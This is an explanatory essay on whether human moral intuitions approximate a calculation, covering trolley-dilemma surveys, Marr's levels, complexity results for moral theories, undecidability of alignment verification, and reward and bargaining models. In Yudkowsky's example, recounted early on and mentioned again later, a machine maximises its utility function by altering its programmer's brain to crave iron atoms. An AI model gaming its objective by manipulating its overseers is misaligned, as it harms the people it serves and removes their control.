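# Human moral intuitions as approximate calculation, and whether a computer can reproduce them without simulating a human mind

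## What is a moral intuition, and in what sense could it be a calculation?

A moral intuition is a judgment that something is right or wrong that comes to mind without conscious reasoning from a rule. Much of what psychologists know about these judgments comes from short invented dilemmas, above all two stories about a runaway trolley. In the first, the trolley is heading for five people, and someone standing at a switch can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, there is no side track, and the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley and kill him.

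Both cases offer a choice between one death and five, yet people judge the two acts very differently. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, presented versions of both stories to website visitors and compared the 2,646 people whose first dilemma was one of the two. Of those who read about turning the train, 89% judged it permissible, compared with 11% of those who read about shoving the man. Every subgroup large enough to test split the same way, whatever its age, religion, schooling or exposure to moral philosophy. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, later collected answers from 70,000 people and found more support for turning the train than for shoving the man in every country. On average, 81% endorsed turning the train and 51% endorsed shoving the man.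 The second figure is far higher than 11%, but the wording differed (Awad and colleagues asked what the man in the story should do, not what was permissible), and their volunteers included an unusual number of young, college-educated men. The ranking of the two cases is therefore well supported, while the claim that most people condemn shoving the man depends more on whom one asks and how.

Few people can explain the difference. Hauser and colleagues asked for explanations from people who had accepted turning the train and rejected the shove, and they set a very low bar: an answer passed if it named any factual difference between the stories and rested the judgment on it. Of 597 explanations they discarded 267 that were blank or that added facts, for instance that a man's body cannot stop a train. Of the other 330, 70% failed. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others defended the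 switch by counting lives and condemned the shove because killing is wrong, without reconciling the two. (When people cling to a verdict they cannot justify at all, psychologists speak of moral dumbfounding.)

The blindness is partial, though. In *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) found that people tend to mention whether the harm came from an action or an omission, and whether it involved physical contact. They tend not to mention whether the harm was a means to the goal or a foreseen side effect, even though that distinction affects their verdicts. Hauser and colleagues studied this distinction with a second pair of stories, both about someone throwing a switch. When the harm to the one man was the means of saving the five, 56% called the act permissible; when it was a side effect, 72% did. Only three of the 23 usable explanations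 for judging that pair differently passed the test.

Philosophers, too, have had trouble stating the rule. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley in 1967, proposed that killing one is worse than letting five die. That explains why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply five dying patients with organs. It also allows the driver of a trolley to steer towards one person rather than five, since the driver kills somebody either way. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing only lets five people die, so Foot's principle forbids throwing the switch, but Thomson felt that the bystander may throw it.

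People often make non-moral judgments without being able to state a rule, too. In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, Allman and Woodward (2008) place moral intuition on the fast, automatic side of a dual-process theory of the mind. They compare it to the skill of an experienced nurse in a unit for premature babies. A novice had noticed that one baby was lethargic and a little cool, but thought it was stable. The experienced nurse saw mottled skin and a rounded belly, felt that the baby looked wrong, and told the doctor it was in serious trouble. The baby was developing sepsis. Such a nurse has learned over many cases which signs go with illness, because tests later confirmed or refuted each guess, but may still be unable to write the rule down. Some process turned the signs into a judgment, and it seems fair to call that a calculation. It is less clear whether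 the same is true of judgments about the footbridge case, if only because no blood test can confirm or refute them.

The obvious candidate for a moral calculation is counting the dead. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their outcomes are. The mathematical tool that fits it is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that a better outcome gets a higher number. The crudest one for trolleys is

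U(outcome) = −(number of people killed)

Acting scores −1 and refraining scores −5 in both stories, so this function ranks the push as far above refraining as it ranks the switch. Most of Hauser's respondents were not computing this function. A function could separate the cases if its description of an outcome included how the one person died, but somebody would have to decide how much each such feature counts.

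The formula above is a closed utility function, meaning that somebody writes it out in full in advance instead of having a program learn it from cases. Closed functions can go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, gives an example in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). Suppose a programmer wants a machine to do whatever the programmer wants, and gives it a function that awards one point for each unit of anything the programmer weakly desires and two for each unit of anything the programmer strongly desires. The machine scores highest by altering the programmer's brain so that the programmer strongly desires something easy to make, such as iron atoms, and then making a great many of them.

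### Marr's levels and three meanings of "reproduce"

David Marr, a vision scientist, argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that understanding any information-processing machine requires answering three separate questions. His example was a cash register, but a pocket calculator adding up a shopping bill works just as well.

One question is which function the device computes, and why that one. The calculator computes addition, which takes the pair 3 and 4 to 7. Addition suits a bill because shoppers expect buying nothing to cost nothing, the order of the goods to make no difference, paying for them in two piles to cost the same as paying for them in one, and returning an item to cancel its price. According to Marr, these conditions are enough to single out addition.

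Another question is how the device represents numbers and what procedure it follows to add them. It could add decimal digits from the right, carrying when a column passes 9, or it could convert everything to binary, add, and convert back. Marr noted that pocket calculators mostly work in decimal while general-purpose computers convert, and the total comes out the same. The hardware is a separate question, because a child adding on paper may be following the same procedure that the calculator's transistors carry out.

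The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example closer to moral judgment, in which the function is to pick the option with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. A person could work out every average, look only at the most likely result of each option, or imagine a few possible results of each and average those. The last two methods take less work and usually come close to the right answer. An intuition could likewise be a calculation without feeling like one, if a rough procedure approximates some function and only the result reaches consciousness. Some philosophers of science object to treating the levels as independent, since knowing how the parts of a brain work can help to identify what it computes. That seems a fair warning about method, but several procedures can still serve one function.

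A program can therefore "reproduce" human moral judgment in three senses, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

In the least demanding sense, a program reproduces people's moral intuitions if its answers match theirs on some set of cases. A lookup table that stores "switch, permissible; footbridge, not permissible" would do this, just as a printed table of sums matches a calculator on every sum it contains.

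Computing the same function requires more than reproducing the table, because the answers must also match in cases the table doesn't include. For example, the man on the footbridge might have agreed to be pushed, or the five people on the track might have sabotaged the brakes.

Going through the same mental steps as a person is a stricter requirement still, and matching answers alone cannot establish it. Marr relied on errors as evidence, because different procedures fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. He and a colleague, Tomaso Poggio, had devised two procedures for combining the images from the left and right eye. Both computed the same thing, but experiments on human vision counted against the first and in favour of the second.

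If moral intuitions are approximations, then human verdicts contain errors, and a program could aim to reproduce either the function that people approximate or the answers they actually give, errors included. These two tasks are easy to tell apart in arithmetic, where working out 19 × 103 requires multiplication, but predicting what a tired child will write for it requires a model of tired children.

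### Yudkowsky's account of morality as a computation

Yudkowsky built a theory of morality on that distinction. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he argues that the word "right" names a function that takes in a situation and checks whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and so on through a very long list, which also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind. Nobody can write this function out, because it is too large and the people who use it cannot inspect it. In his theory, what a person values today approximates what they would value after hearing every argument.

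Calling this a computation helps to explain how people can discover a moral answer just by thinking. Someone who knows that a rectangle of pebbles measures 19 by 103 may not know that it contains 1,957 pebbles, but can work it out without looking again. In Yudkowsky's parallel, someone sees a slave being whipped and thinks nothing of it, then later imagines being the slave and concludes that slavery is wrong. Someone can have a program, or be one, without knowing its outputs, even if the program is short. Yudkowsky cites a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with six states and two symbols, which a person could describe aloud in ten seconds but which runs for about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps before it stops.

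The account also allows for moral error. If a cosmic ray hits a transistor and the calculator displays 1959, 19 × 103 is still 1957. *Morality as Fixed Computation* contrasts two imaginary calculators. One works out 2 + 3. The other works out what it will display when somebody presses 2, + and 3, so anything it displays is correct. Yudkowsky holds that people are like the first. If a pill made someone want to kill, killing would not become right, because the pill would have changed the person but not the function. The machine that made its programmer crave iron atoms, by contrast, treated whatever the programmer wanted as the correct answer.

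All this assumes that the calculation has a correct answer. One reader of Yudkowsky's posts asked what to do if 90% of calculators gave 1967 for 19 × 103. We can check the arithmetic by counting pebbles, but for morality we can examine only our own minds and other people's. Another reader doubted that the physical facts about a brain determine which function it computes and which of its outputs are mistakes. The same person might hear the same arguments in a different order and reach different but equally firm convictions, and it is hard to see which set would be the correct output.

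The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, asked where each person's function comes from. If someone's values change late in life, was that person wrong before, or did "should" mean something different earlier? Ord also agreed with another commenter that philosophers would usually call the position moral relativism, since no fact makes one person's function more correct than another's except by the standards of those functions.

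Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of worry relies on people being similar. Three people who find a pie will all think of dividing it into thirds, and on this view, people with intact brains share enough that many of their disagreements might dissolve with more facts and more time. *The Meaning of Right* adds that the extrapolation holds only as far as it turns out to be coherent. This answer depends on an uncertain claim about human psychology, which surveys of the kind described above cannot settle. If 89% of people accept turning the train and 11% do not, that split is consistent with the minority having made a mistake, but also with their computing a different function correctly.

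### Predicting a judgment and finding out what is right

The verdicts are still facts about people, and researchers can study them without settling who is correct. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, distinguishes the normative sense of "morality" (what is actually good or bad) from the descriptive sense (what people consider good or bad). Cognitive scientists have mostly studied morality in the descriptive sense. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes how a brain comes to label an act "right", which is a question for cognitive science, from what is right. Answering the first question may help answer the second.

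An accuracy score that compares a program's answers with human answers measures how often the program agrees with the people who supplied them. A model could correctly predict that 89 people in 100 will accept turning the train even if those 89 are wrong to accept it. If its makers fitted such a model to the judgments of a slave-holding society, it would label slavery acceptable more reliably as its accuracy improved.

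## Could anyone carry out the exact calculation?

Even if somebody wrote out a utility function that everyone accepted, finding the best act could still take far too long. People often have to choose a combination of acts, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of acts available.

Suppose an official is choosing among 30 relief measures after a flood and can see at once how much good any package of them would do. If the measures did not affect one another, the official could check each one separately, keep those that do good, and finish after 30 checks. But relief measures do affect one another. Sending food lorries and clearing the blocked road feed people only if both are done. Flying patients into a hospital and evacuating the same hospital may each be sensible, but doing both makes no sense. If any package can turn out better or worse than its parts suggest,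 the official has to check every package, because any unchecked one could be the best.

Each of the 30 measures is either in or out, so there are 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 packages, excluding the empty one. Checking one per second would take about 34 years. The example adapts one from Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), which uses ingredients at a salad bar, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but taste terrible together.

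A faster computer helps only while the number of measures is small. At a billion packages a second, checking every package takes about a second for 30 measures, 13 days for 50 and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60 measures, which is the time needed at one package a second.) The order of the measures can matter too, since the road has to be clear before the lorries set off. Ten measures make 1,023 packages, but 9,864,100 plans if order is counted.

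### Tractable and intractable problems

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The official needs n checks if the n measures are independent, but 2ⁿ − 1 if they interact freely, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. The definition only roughly matches what is practical. A problem whose best method takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable although nobody could use that method, while 2ⁿ steps are manageable when n is 5.

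The official's problem is extreme because the values of the packages follow no pattern. Suppose instead that they follow a simple one: each measure has its own value, each pair of measures adds a bonus or a penalty, and a package's value is the sum of these. Thirty measures make only 435 pairs, so the whole description fits on a few pages. The official can quickly check a claim that a particular package saves at least 500 people, but finding such a package is much harder.

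Yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check make up a class called NP. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Choosing the best package with pairwise bonuses is NP-hard. Nobody has found a tractable method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

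### What each kind of moral theory would have to compute

Stenseke collected results about the problems posed by three families of moral theory. Combining acts is only the first difficulty for consequentialism, because a real official also has to predict what each combination will do. One standard tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts with arrows showing which affect which, and a probability for each dependence. Stenseke draws one for a trolley case with eight yes-or-no facts, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the operators are stressed, whether the trolley runs away and whether someone pulls the lever. One can use the network to calculate, for instance, how likely the five people are to be in danger on a holiday.

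The calculation is easy when each fact depends only on the one before it, even in long chains, but it is NP-hard when the arrows between facts can run in any pattern. Getting an answer that is guaranteed to be close to the exact one is also NP-hard, so even if intuitions are only approximations, the problem is not automatically tractable. If P ≠ NP, any quick rule of thumb for this problem must sometimes be badly wrong.

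Planning is harder still when the situation keeps changing and the planner sees only part of it. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, where an unwatched child may get up to mischief. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Those problems include all of NP. If the plan also has no end date, choosing the best one under partial information becomes undecidable, which means no program can give the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time.

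Duty-based ethics seems to require much less computation. Applying a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes one look-up. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that checking a plan against some duty-based principles takes time proportional to the size of the problem, while checking it against utilitarianism (the form of consequentialism that maximises total well-being) is PSPACE-hard.

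Applying moral rules becomes difficult again when the rules have to be general. "Do no harm" helps only an agent who can predict what will cause harm. The Golden Rule is quick to apply if the agent consults only its own preferences, since 20 possible acts and 10 preferences make 200 comparisons. Consulting the preferences of 1,000 other people raises that to 200,000, which is still easy for a computer, but somebody has to find out what those people want. Finding stable rules that would produce the greatest joint benefit if everyone followed them is NP-hard in general. Reasoning in formal logics of obligation and permission is often PSPACE-hard, although at least one restricted version is tractable.

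Stenseke also suggests that no moral language can be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean. This doesn't seem to follow, because multiplication is still decidable when two calculators give different answers to 19 × 103.

Virtue ethics, which puts good character before rules or outcomes, moves much of the work from the moment of decision to an earlier period of learning. Someone who has learned to recognise courage may need no calculation at all when the time comes. Learning theory gives an estimate of how many examples are enough:

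n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner considers possible, ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate, and δ is the chance of doing worse than that. The formula assumes that one of the rules is correct and that later cases come from the same source as the examples. A learner who considers a million rules and wants at most 5% errors with 99% confidence needs about 370 examples.

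If 20 yes-or-no features describe each case, there are 1,048,576 possible cases, and a learner with no prior idea of what the rule looks like has to consider every way of labeling them right or wrong. The formula then gives a figure of about 14.5 million examples, many more than there are cases. Learning therefore depends on assumptions that rule out most candidate rules in advance, and Stenseke argues that in ethics those assumptions need a moral justification. He also acknowledges that learning programs often do better in practice than the theory can explain.

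### How much follows from the worst case

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This follows from the results above, assuming P ≠ NP, if a perfect machine is one that finds the best act in every possible case within a tractable number of steps. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness implies that every method is slow or wrong on some cases, and those cases may be rare or bizarre.

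How long the exact calculation takes depends heavily on the case. Suppose the 30 flood measures belong to six districts, five to each, and nothing done in one district affects another. The official can then find the best package for each district separately. Each district has 31 packages, so the whole job takes 186 checks, or about three minutes instead of 34 years. Whether real moral choices usually divide up like this is an empirical question that we cannot answer with complexity theory. The trolley dilemmas have only two options each, so the number of options cannot explain why people reject the shove from the footbridge.

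Stenseke also draws a conclusion about people. They do reach moral judgments, often quickly, so whatever they compute must be something that a limited mind can compute. He calls this the Moral Tractability Thesis. It allows the number of steps to grow exponentially in some feature of the problem, provided that the feature stays small, as the number of measures per district did in the flood. A psychologist who proposes that people work out the best possible plan would have to show what keeps the problem small.

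Stenseke also thinks that a moral theory meant to guide people should not demand calculations they cannot do, and that before blaming someone for a wrong act, we should ask whether they could have worked out the right answer. Many consequentialists would accept the second point but resist the first. They can say that their theory states which act is best, and that other rules can help people find that act.

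### The argument from undecidability

Some writers go further and claim that a computer could not carry out the exact calculation even with unlimited time. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) bases this claim on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. According to the paper, a machine therefore cannot determine in advance whether its moral reasoning will ever reach an answer. The paper gives the example of a military drone that may go on deliberating where a human operator would decide.

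Turing's theorem does not support such a broad conclusion. It shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it stops, but many programs clearly do stop, such as one that compares 30 options and picks the best. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, but *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that it does not prevent anyone from settling particular cases.

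The drone's makers could also give it a time limit, after which it takes the best option found so far. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* concedes that the drone could compute some of its decisions, and does not argue that a human operator would always manage to decide. People also dither, and an operator who decides because time has run out relies on the same kind of limit.

A related debate is about whether anyone can verify a program's behaviour. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can tell, for every possible AI program, whether all its outputs are acceptable. But they point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and so always stops. The question is therefore decidable for such a network, because in principle someone could test it on every input. Nobody could finish the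 test in practice, since an input of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. Language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) also stop, because their makers cap the length of the output. Running one in a loop with no limit brings the difficulty back.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that checking even one fixed, finite system can be PSPACE-hard, and that no method works for all finite systems. Neither result prevents a program from giving good moral answers, just as a trusted friend can give good advice even though nobody can prove that the friend always will.

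### Deciding what to leave out

An agent that cannot consider everything has to decide what to ignore. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, built a mathematical model of that decision. They represent a moral situation as a network, with a point for each person or other being that matters and a link wherever one can affect another. Breadth is the number of points and links that the agent represents separately. Depth is the number of steps that the agent looks ahead. Regret is the good that the agent loses compared with an agent that has no limits:

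regret = M(best plan) − M(chosen plan)

M is the total welfare that a plan produces over all future steps, with later steps counting for less.

The worked example is an online network with five users: two extremists, two moderates, and a connector who knows all four. The five users and the six links between them give a full breadth of 11. Each user has a polarisation score, which starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. Sanctioning an extremist or the connector cuts that user's score to 0.2 at once, but it also causes resentment, which raises the score again and spreads to other users. Welfare at each step is the negative of the average squared score, minus a small penalty for differences between linked users.

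Right after the moderators of the network sanction the two extremists, the scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0. The average square is 0.088, and the penalty brings welfare to −0.105. If they sanction the connector as well, welfare is −0.025, which looks better. The totals over longer periods tell against it (numbers closer to zero are better):

| Steps counted | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
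|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| All | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, whose resentment later reaches everyone, and ends up with a regret of about 0.32. A planner that looks ten steps ahead avoids the mistake. Too little breadth can cause the same loss. A planner that treats the extremists and the connector as one group has to sanction all three or none, however far ahead it looks. Kanwal and colleagues compare only three of the 32 possible sets of users to sanction, so the regret against the best of all 32 could be larger.

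Breadth and depth compete for the same resources. The simplest version of the model's cost formula is breadth × (1 + depth). With a budget of 132, an agent can look 11 steps ahead in the five-user network, or two steps ahead in a network with a breadth of 44. Kanwal and colleagues interpret moral theories as different ways of using such a budget. A utilitarian considers many people. A contractualist, who holds that right acts are those allowed by terms the people affected would agree to, considers fewer people but follows the consequences for each of them further. A virtue ethicist relies on learned dispositions and does not look ahead at all. Kanwal and colleagues describe these pairings as schematic. In a different theory, resource-rational contractualism, agreement is what people's quick judgments approximate.

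The simple formula for the amount of computation leaves out the number of plans that the agent has to compare, which is why the official needed 34 years. It also assumes that the agent knows exactly how the situation will develop and what counts as welfare. The assumption about welfare matters most. Suppose a critic thinks that silencing a user is wrong in itself, and subtracts 0.4 for each sanction. Sanctioning the two extremists then scores −0.634 − 0.8 = −1.434, which is worse than the −1.348 for doing nothing. By the critic's function, the planner that looked ten steps ahead chose badly, and looking a thousand steps ahead would not have helped.

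Kanwal and colleagues argue that imitating human judgments risks copying the limits of human thinking, and that AI systems should instead reason more broadly and deeply as their computing power grows, though they later call the implications for artificial systems "primarily diagnostic". Their proposal amounts to computing the function that people approximate instead of predicting the answers people give. That works for multiplication, where we know the function and can ignore the tired child's mistakes. But in ethics, people's judgments are a large part of the evidence about what the function is. If a machine has the wrong function, searching further only makes it better at pursuing the wrong thing, like Yudkowsky's machine with its iron atoms.

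## What might moral intuitions be approximating?

Moral intuitions can be approximations only if there is something they approximate, just as 1,947 is a close answer to 19 × 103 only because the exact answer is 1,957. Psychologists have proposed that moral intuitions approximate the total welfare of everyone affected, the reward or punishment that similar acts brought in the past, or the agreement that the people affected would reach if they could negotiate. There may also be no single target, because different moral responses may have evolved separately and for different reasons.

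### Welfare

People often judge questions of fact by heuristics, short cuts that usually give a good enough answer with much less effort than the full calculation but go wrong in systematic ways. Sunstein (2005), in *Moral heuristics*, argued that people do the same with moral questions, and that some of the resulting judgments are mistaken or even absurd. One such short cut is to avoid any decision you know will kill somebody. This works well almost all the time, because knowingly killing people usually does far more harm than good. But suppose a carmaker could fit an airbag that would save 100 drivers a year and kill one who would otherwise have lived. Someone using the short cut would condemn the airbag, although 99 more people would survive each year with it.

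The verdict on the footbridge might be a mistake of the same kind. Critics have long objected that utilitarianism clashes with common intuitions. Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, replied that this objection loses its force once we understand how much heuristics contribute to those intuitions. Singer also concluded that philosophers should stop testing moral theories by reflective equilibrium, the state reached by adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they agree. Sunstein kept reflective equilibrium as a goal, but warned against treating intuitions as fixed points in seeking it.

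All this assumes that welfare is the right standard. Someone who thinks that knowingly killing a driver is worse than letting 100 die will not accept that the airbag verdict is an error. Adler (2005) pointed out that theorists who don't judge each act by its consequences may deny that Sunstein's examples contain any mistakes. Sunstein had admitted that it is hard to find moral errors that are both tempting and, on reflection, uncontroversial. But in a reply to critics, *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005), he maintained that we can identify the errors without adopting any contentious moral view. Adler thought the judgments were mistaken according to any theory that gives consequences serious weight. That seems too strong, because a theory can give weight to the 99 extra survivors and still give more to the ban on killing.

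People also treat moral rules differently from other shortcuts. They will usually correct a wrongly guessed sum when shown the working, but may stand by a moral rule even when shown the figures for the airbag. *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) therefore separates heuristics from moral rules, which people maintain deliberately even if the rules began as emotional reactions. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, instead criticised Sunstein for offering a theory of people's moral errors without a theory of the underlying competence.

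Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, has tried to work out when people can trust the short cuts. Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the moral mind to a camera. Gut reactions are like the automatic settings, efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning is like the manual mode, slow but able to handle anything. In the footbridge case, the thought of shoving a man triggers an automatic emotional reaction, while counting lives takes conscious reasoning. In a 2014 article with the same main title, Greene argued that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good instincts about unfamiliar problems. He concluded that they should rely more on reasoning for such problems, and that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism.

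A lot then depends on what counts as unfamiliar, a notion that Dale (2020) criticises in *Neurons and normativity*. The footbridge case is unfamiliar if we describe it as a choice about a runaway trolley, but everyone has some experience of shoving and being shoved.

If counting lives takes effort, people in a hurry should do less of it. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which time pressure or mental load had this effect, one that found no effect and one that found the opposite. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene revises the theory, accepting another psychologist's argument that such dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks the dilemmas produce separate emotional and rational responses, mainly because of studies of people with brain damage.

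### Past reward

In 2013 Molly Crockett and Fiery Cushman, one of the psychologists behind the trolley studies described earlier, separately explained the two responses using a distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and programs learn from reward. A model-free learner stores a value for each act, based on how well it has turned out before. A model-based learner uses a model of how the world works to calculate what the act would lead to this time.

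Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, illustrate the difference with a video game. A person who knows how the game works can quickly adapt to a new instruction, such as getting the lowest possible score. A program that has only learned which moves earned points has to start again. The values it stored for each move take little computation to use, but they are wrong once the goal changes.

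A stored value can keep an act feeling wrong in the same way. Suppose a learner updates it after each experience by a fifth of the difference between the result and the old value:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (result − old value)

A girl shoves other children ten times. Each time, somebody gets hurt and she gets a scolding, which together count as −10. The value she stores for shoving starts at 0, drops to −2 after the first shove and −3.6 after the second, and reaches −8.93 after the tenth. Years later, she has to shove another actor onto a hidden mattress in a play. She knows that nobody will get hurt and that the scene will please the audience, which counts as +1. A model-based calculation therefore gives +1, but her stored value is still −8.93, so the shove feels wrong. The stored value rises to −6.94 after one rehearsal and −0.07 after ten. It becomes positive only after the eleventh,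 even though none of the rehearsals hurt anybody.

The same numbers can produce the usual verdicts on the trolley cases. Let each death count as −1, and add the stored value of the act. Throwing the switch has no painful history, so it scores −1, which is better than −5 for doing nothing. Shoving the man scores −1 − 8.93 = −9.93, which is worse than −5. With 50 people on the track, doing nothing would score −50, so shoving him would be better. Some philosophers defend a rule like this, called threshold deontology, on which one should keep to a moral rule until the consequences of keeping it become too bad. Wu and colleagues note some experimental support for it as a description of how people judge. The verdict in the five-person case depends on the size of the stored value. If it were closer to zero than −4, shoving the man would score better than doing nothing.

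This account explains how an intuition can persist after the reason for it is gone, but it has trouble explaining finer distinctions. Hauser and colleagues found that fewer people allow throwing a switch when the man's death is a means than when it is a side effect. A value attached to throwing switches can't distinguish the two cases, so the learner would have to attach values to plans as well. The account also needs to explain how a lesson learned on the playground generalizes to the footbridge case, since hardly anybody has been punished for pushing a person in front of a trolley. Burr and Keeling themselves warn that habit and reasoning don't correspond neatly to model-free and model-based learning, and that the difference is probably one of degree.

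Moral intuitions could approximate both past reward and welfare. If parents mostly scold children for hurting people, the stored values will roughly track harm, and several psychologists have described moral rules as easily computed approximations to maximising welfare. But if parents' scolding and praise tracked something else, the intuitions would too, so a child praised for whipping slaves would store a high value for it.

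### Agreement

Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, think welfare is the wrong target. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and neither gets anything unless they agree. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total dollar value, but the first has no reason to accept. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction for rational bargainers, is the division that maximizes the product of their gains.

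| Tokens for the first person | First person's gain | Second person's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 3 | $3 | $14 | $17 | 42 |
| 5 | $5 | $10 | $15 | 50 |
| 7 | $7 | $6 | $13 | 42 |

An equal split of the tokens gives the largest product, although its total is $5 below the maximum. Levine and colleagues think it is closer to what most people would call fair. Bargaining power changes the result. If the second person would get $4 even without an agreement, only what they get above $4 counts as their gain. The largest product is then 4 × 8 = 32, so the first person gets four tokens and the second gets six.

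Nobody can negotiate before every act that affects someone else. The theory is therefore resource-rational, meaning that it describes people as making the best use of limited time, information and computing power. They can save effort by imagining the negotiation. A hungry person who knows that an absent colleague keeps granola bars in her desk can imagine what she would say if asked for one. Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that the patient would consent. Copying the result of an earlier agreement takes even less effort.

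People can also save effort by agreeing on terms that cover many cases. They can settle how much weight each person's welfare gets, then choose whatever gives the best weighted total. Levine and colleagues suggest that people often negotiate these weights through emotion, as when a child complains that a sister got more juice. People can also adopt a rule, which is most useful when it is general enough to cover many cases and specific enough to be right in most of them. "Don't steal money from the woman in the floral dress in this café on May 7" would never give a wrong answer but is hardly worth learning, while "Don't do anything" is easy to apply but usually wrong. To judge a possible rule, people can use what Levine and colleagues call universalization, asking what would happen if everybody acted that way, as they do when deciding whether to litter.

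In this theory, counting lives and following rules are both substitutes for negotiation. The best evidence comes from cases where the substitutes give different answers. In one experiment, people read about someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of reach. A simple property rule forbids this however the money is divided, and a simple sum of the gains ignores who gets the money. People found it acceptable to paint the house if the neighbour received a share large enough that they would have agreed, which fits neither approach. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has since worked towards a probabilistic model of such imagined bargains.

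The theory may also explain why people allow some exceptions to a rule and refuse others. A customer who was given the wrong coffee may go straight to the front of the queue, but a customer in a hurry may not. Skipping the queue would save both the same amount of time, but the first customer has already waited and the second is trying to avoid waiting.

Agreement does not explain the trolley verdicts so easily. The man on the footbridge would refuse to be shoved, but the man on the side track would also refuse to be run over. If all six people had to agree before knowing their places, they would presumably accept both acts, since each would raise a person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. To explain why people judge the two cases differently, the theory needs a stored rule against attacking people, much as the reward account needs a stored value.

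The main objection is that people can agree to things that are wrong. A worker with no better option may accept a very low wage in terrible conditions, and both sides gain. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people would still condemn the deal. They suggest that people negotiating general rules for a whole society, who might be strong in some situations and weak in others, would favour more equal terms. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that the theory conflates two ideas of agreement, one based on self-interest and one based on what people can justify to each other, and that judgments about unequal parties require the second.

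That was one of 27 commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published on the theory in June 2026. Some of the others have data or cases that bear directly on what moral intuitions might be approximating. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two scenarios with solutions of the kind Nash described. More than 80% called the solution immoral in one scenario, and this was also the most common answer in the other. This is some evidence, though from only two scenarios, that people's moral judgments don't simply follow the bargaining solution. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, points to judgments about beings who cannot bargain.

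Even when moral intuitions should approximate what people would agree to, people may be bad at imagining that agreement. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite research showing that negotiators overestimate the strength of their own arguments, the fairness of their own positions and how far others will agree with them. Similarly, a hungry person may overestimate how willing a colleague would be to share her granola bars.

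### No single target

Levine and colleagues do not claim to explain the condemnation of acts without victims, such as consensual incest. They also leave out the duty to care for one's own children, because babies have so little bargaining power. Natural selection gives a more obvious explanation of this duty. According to the standard theory of kin selection, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. A child's relatedness to a parent is one half, so parental help tends to spread when the child gains more than twice what the parent loses, without the parent having to calculate any of this.

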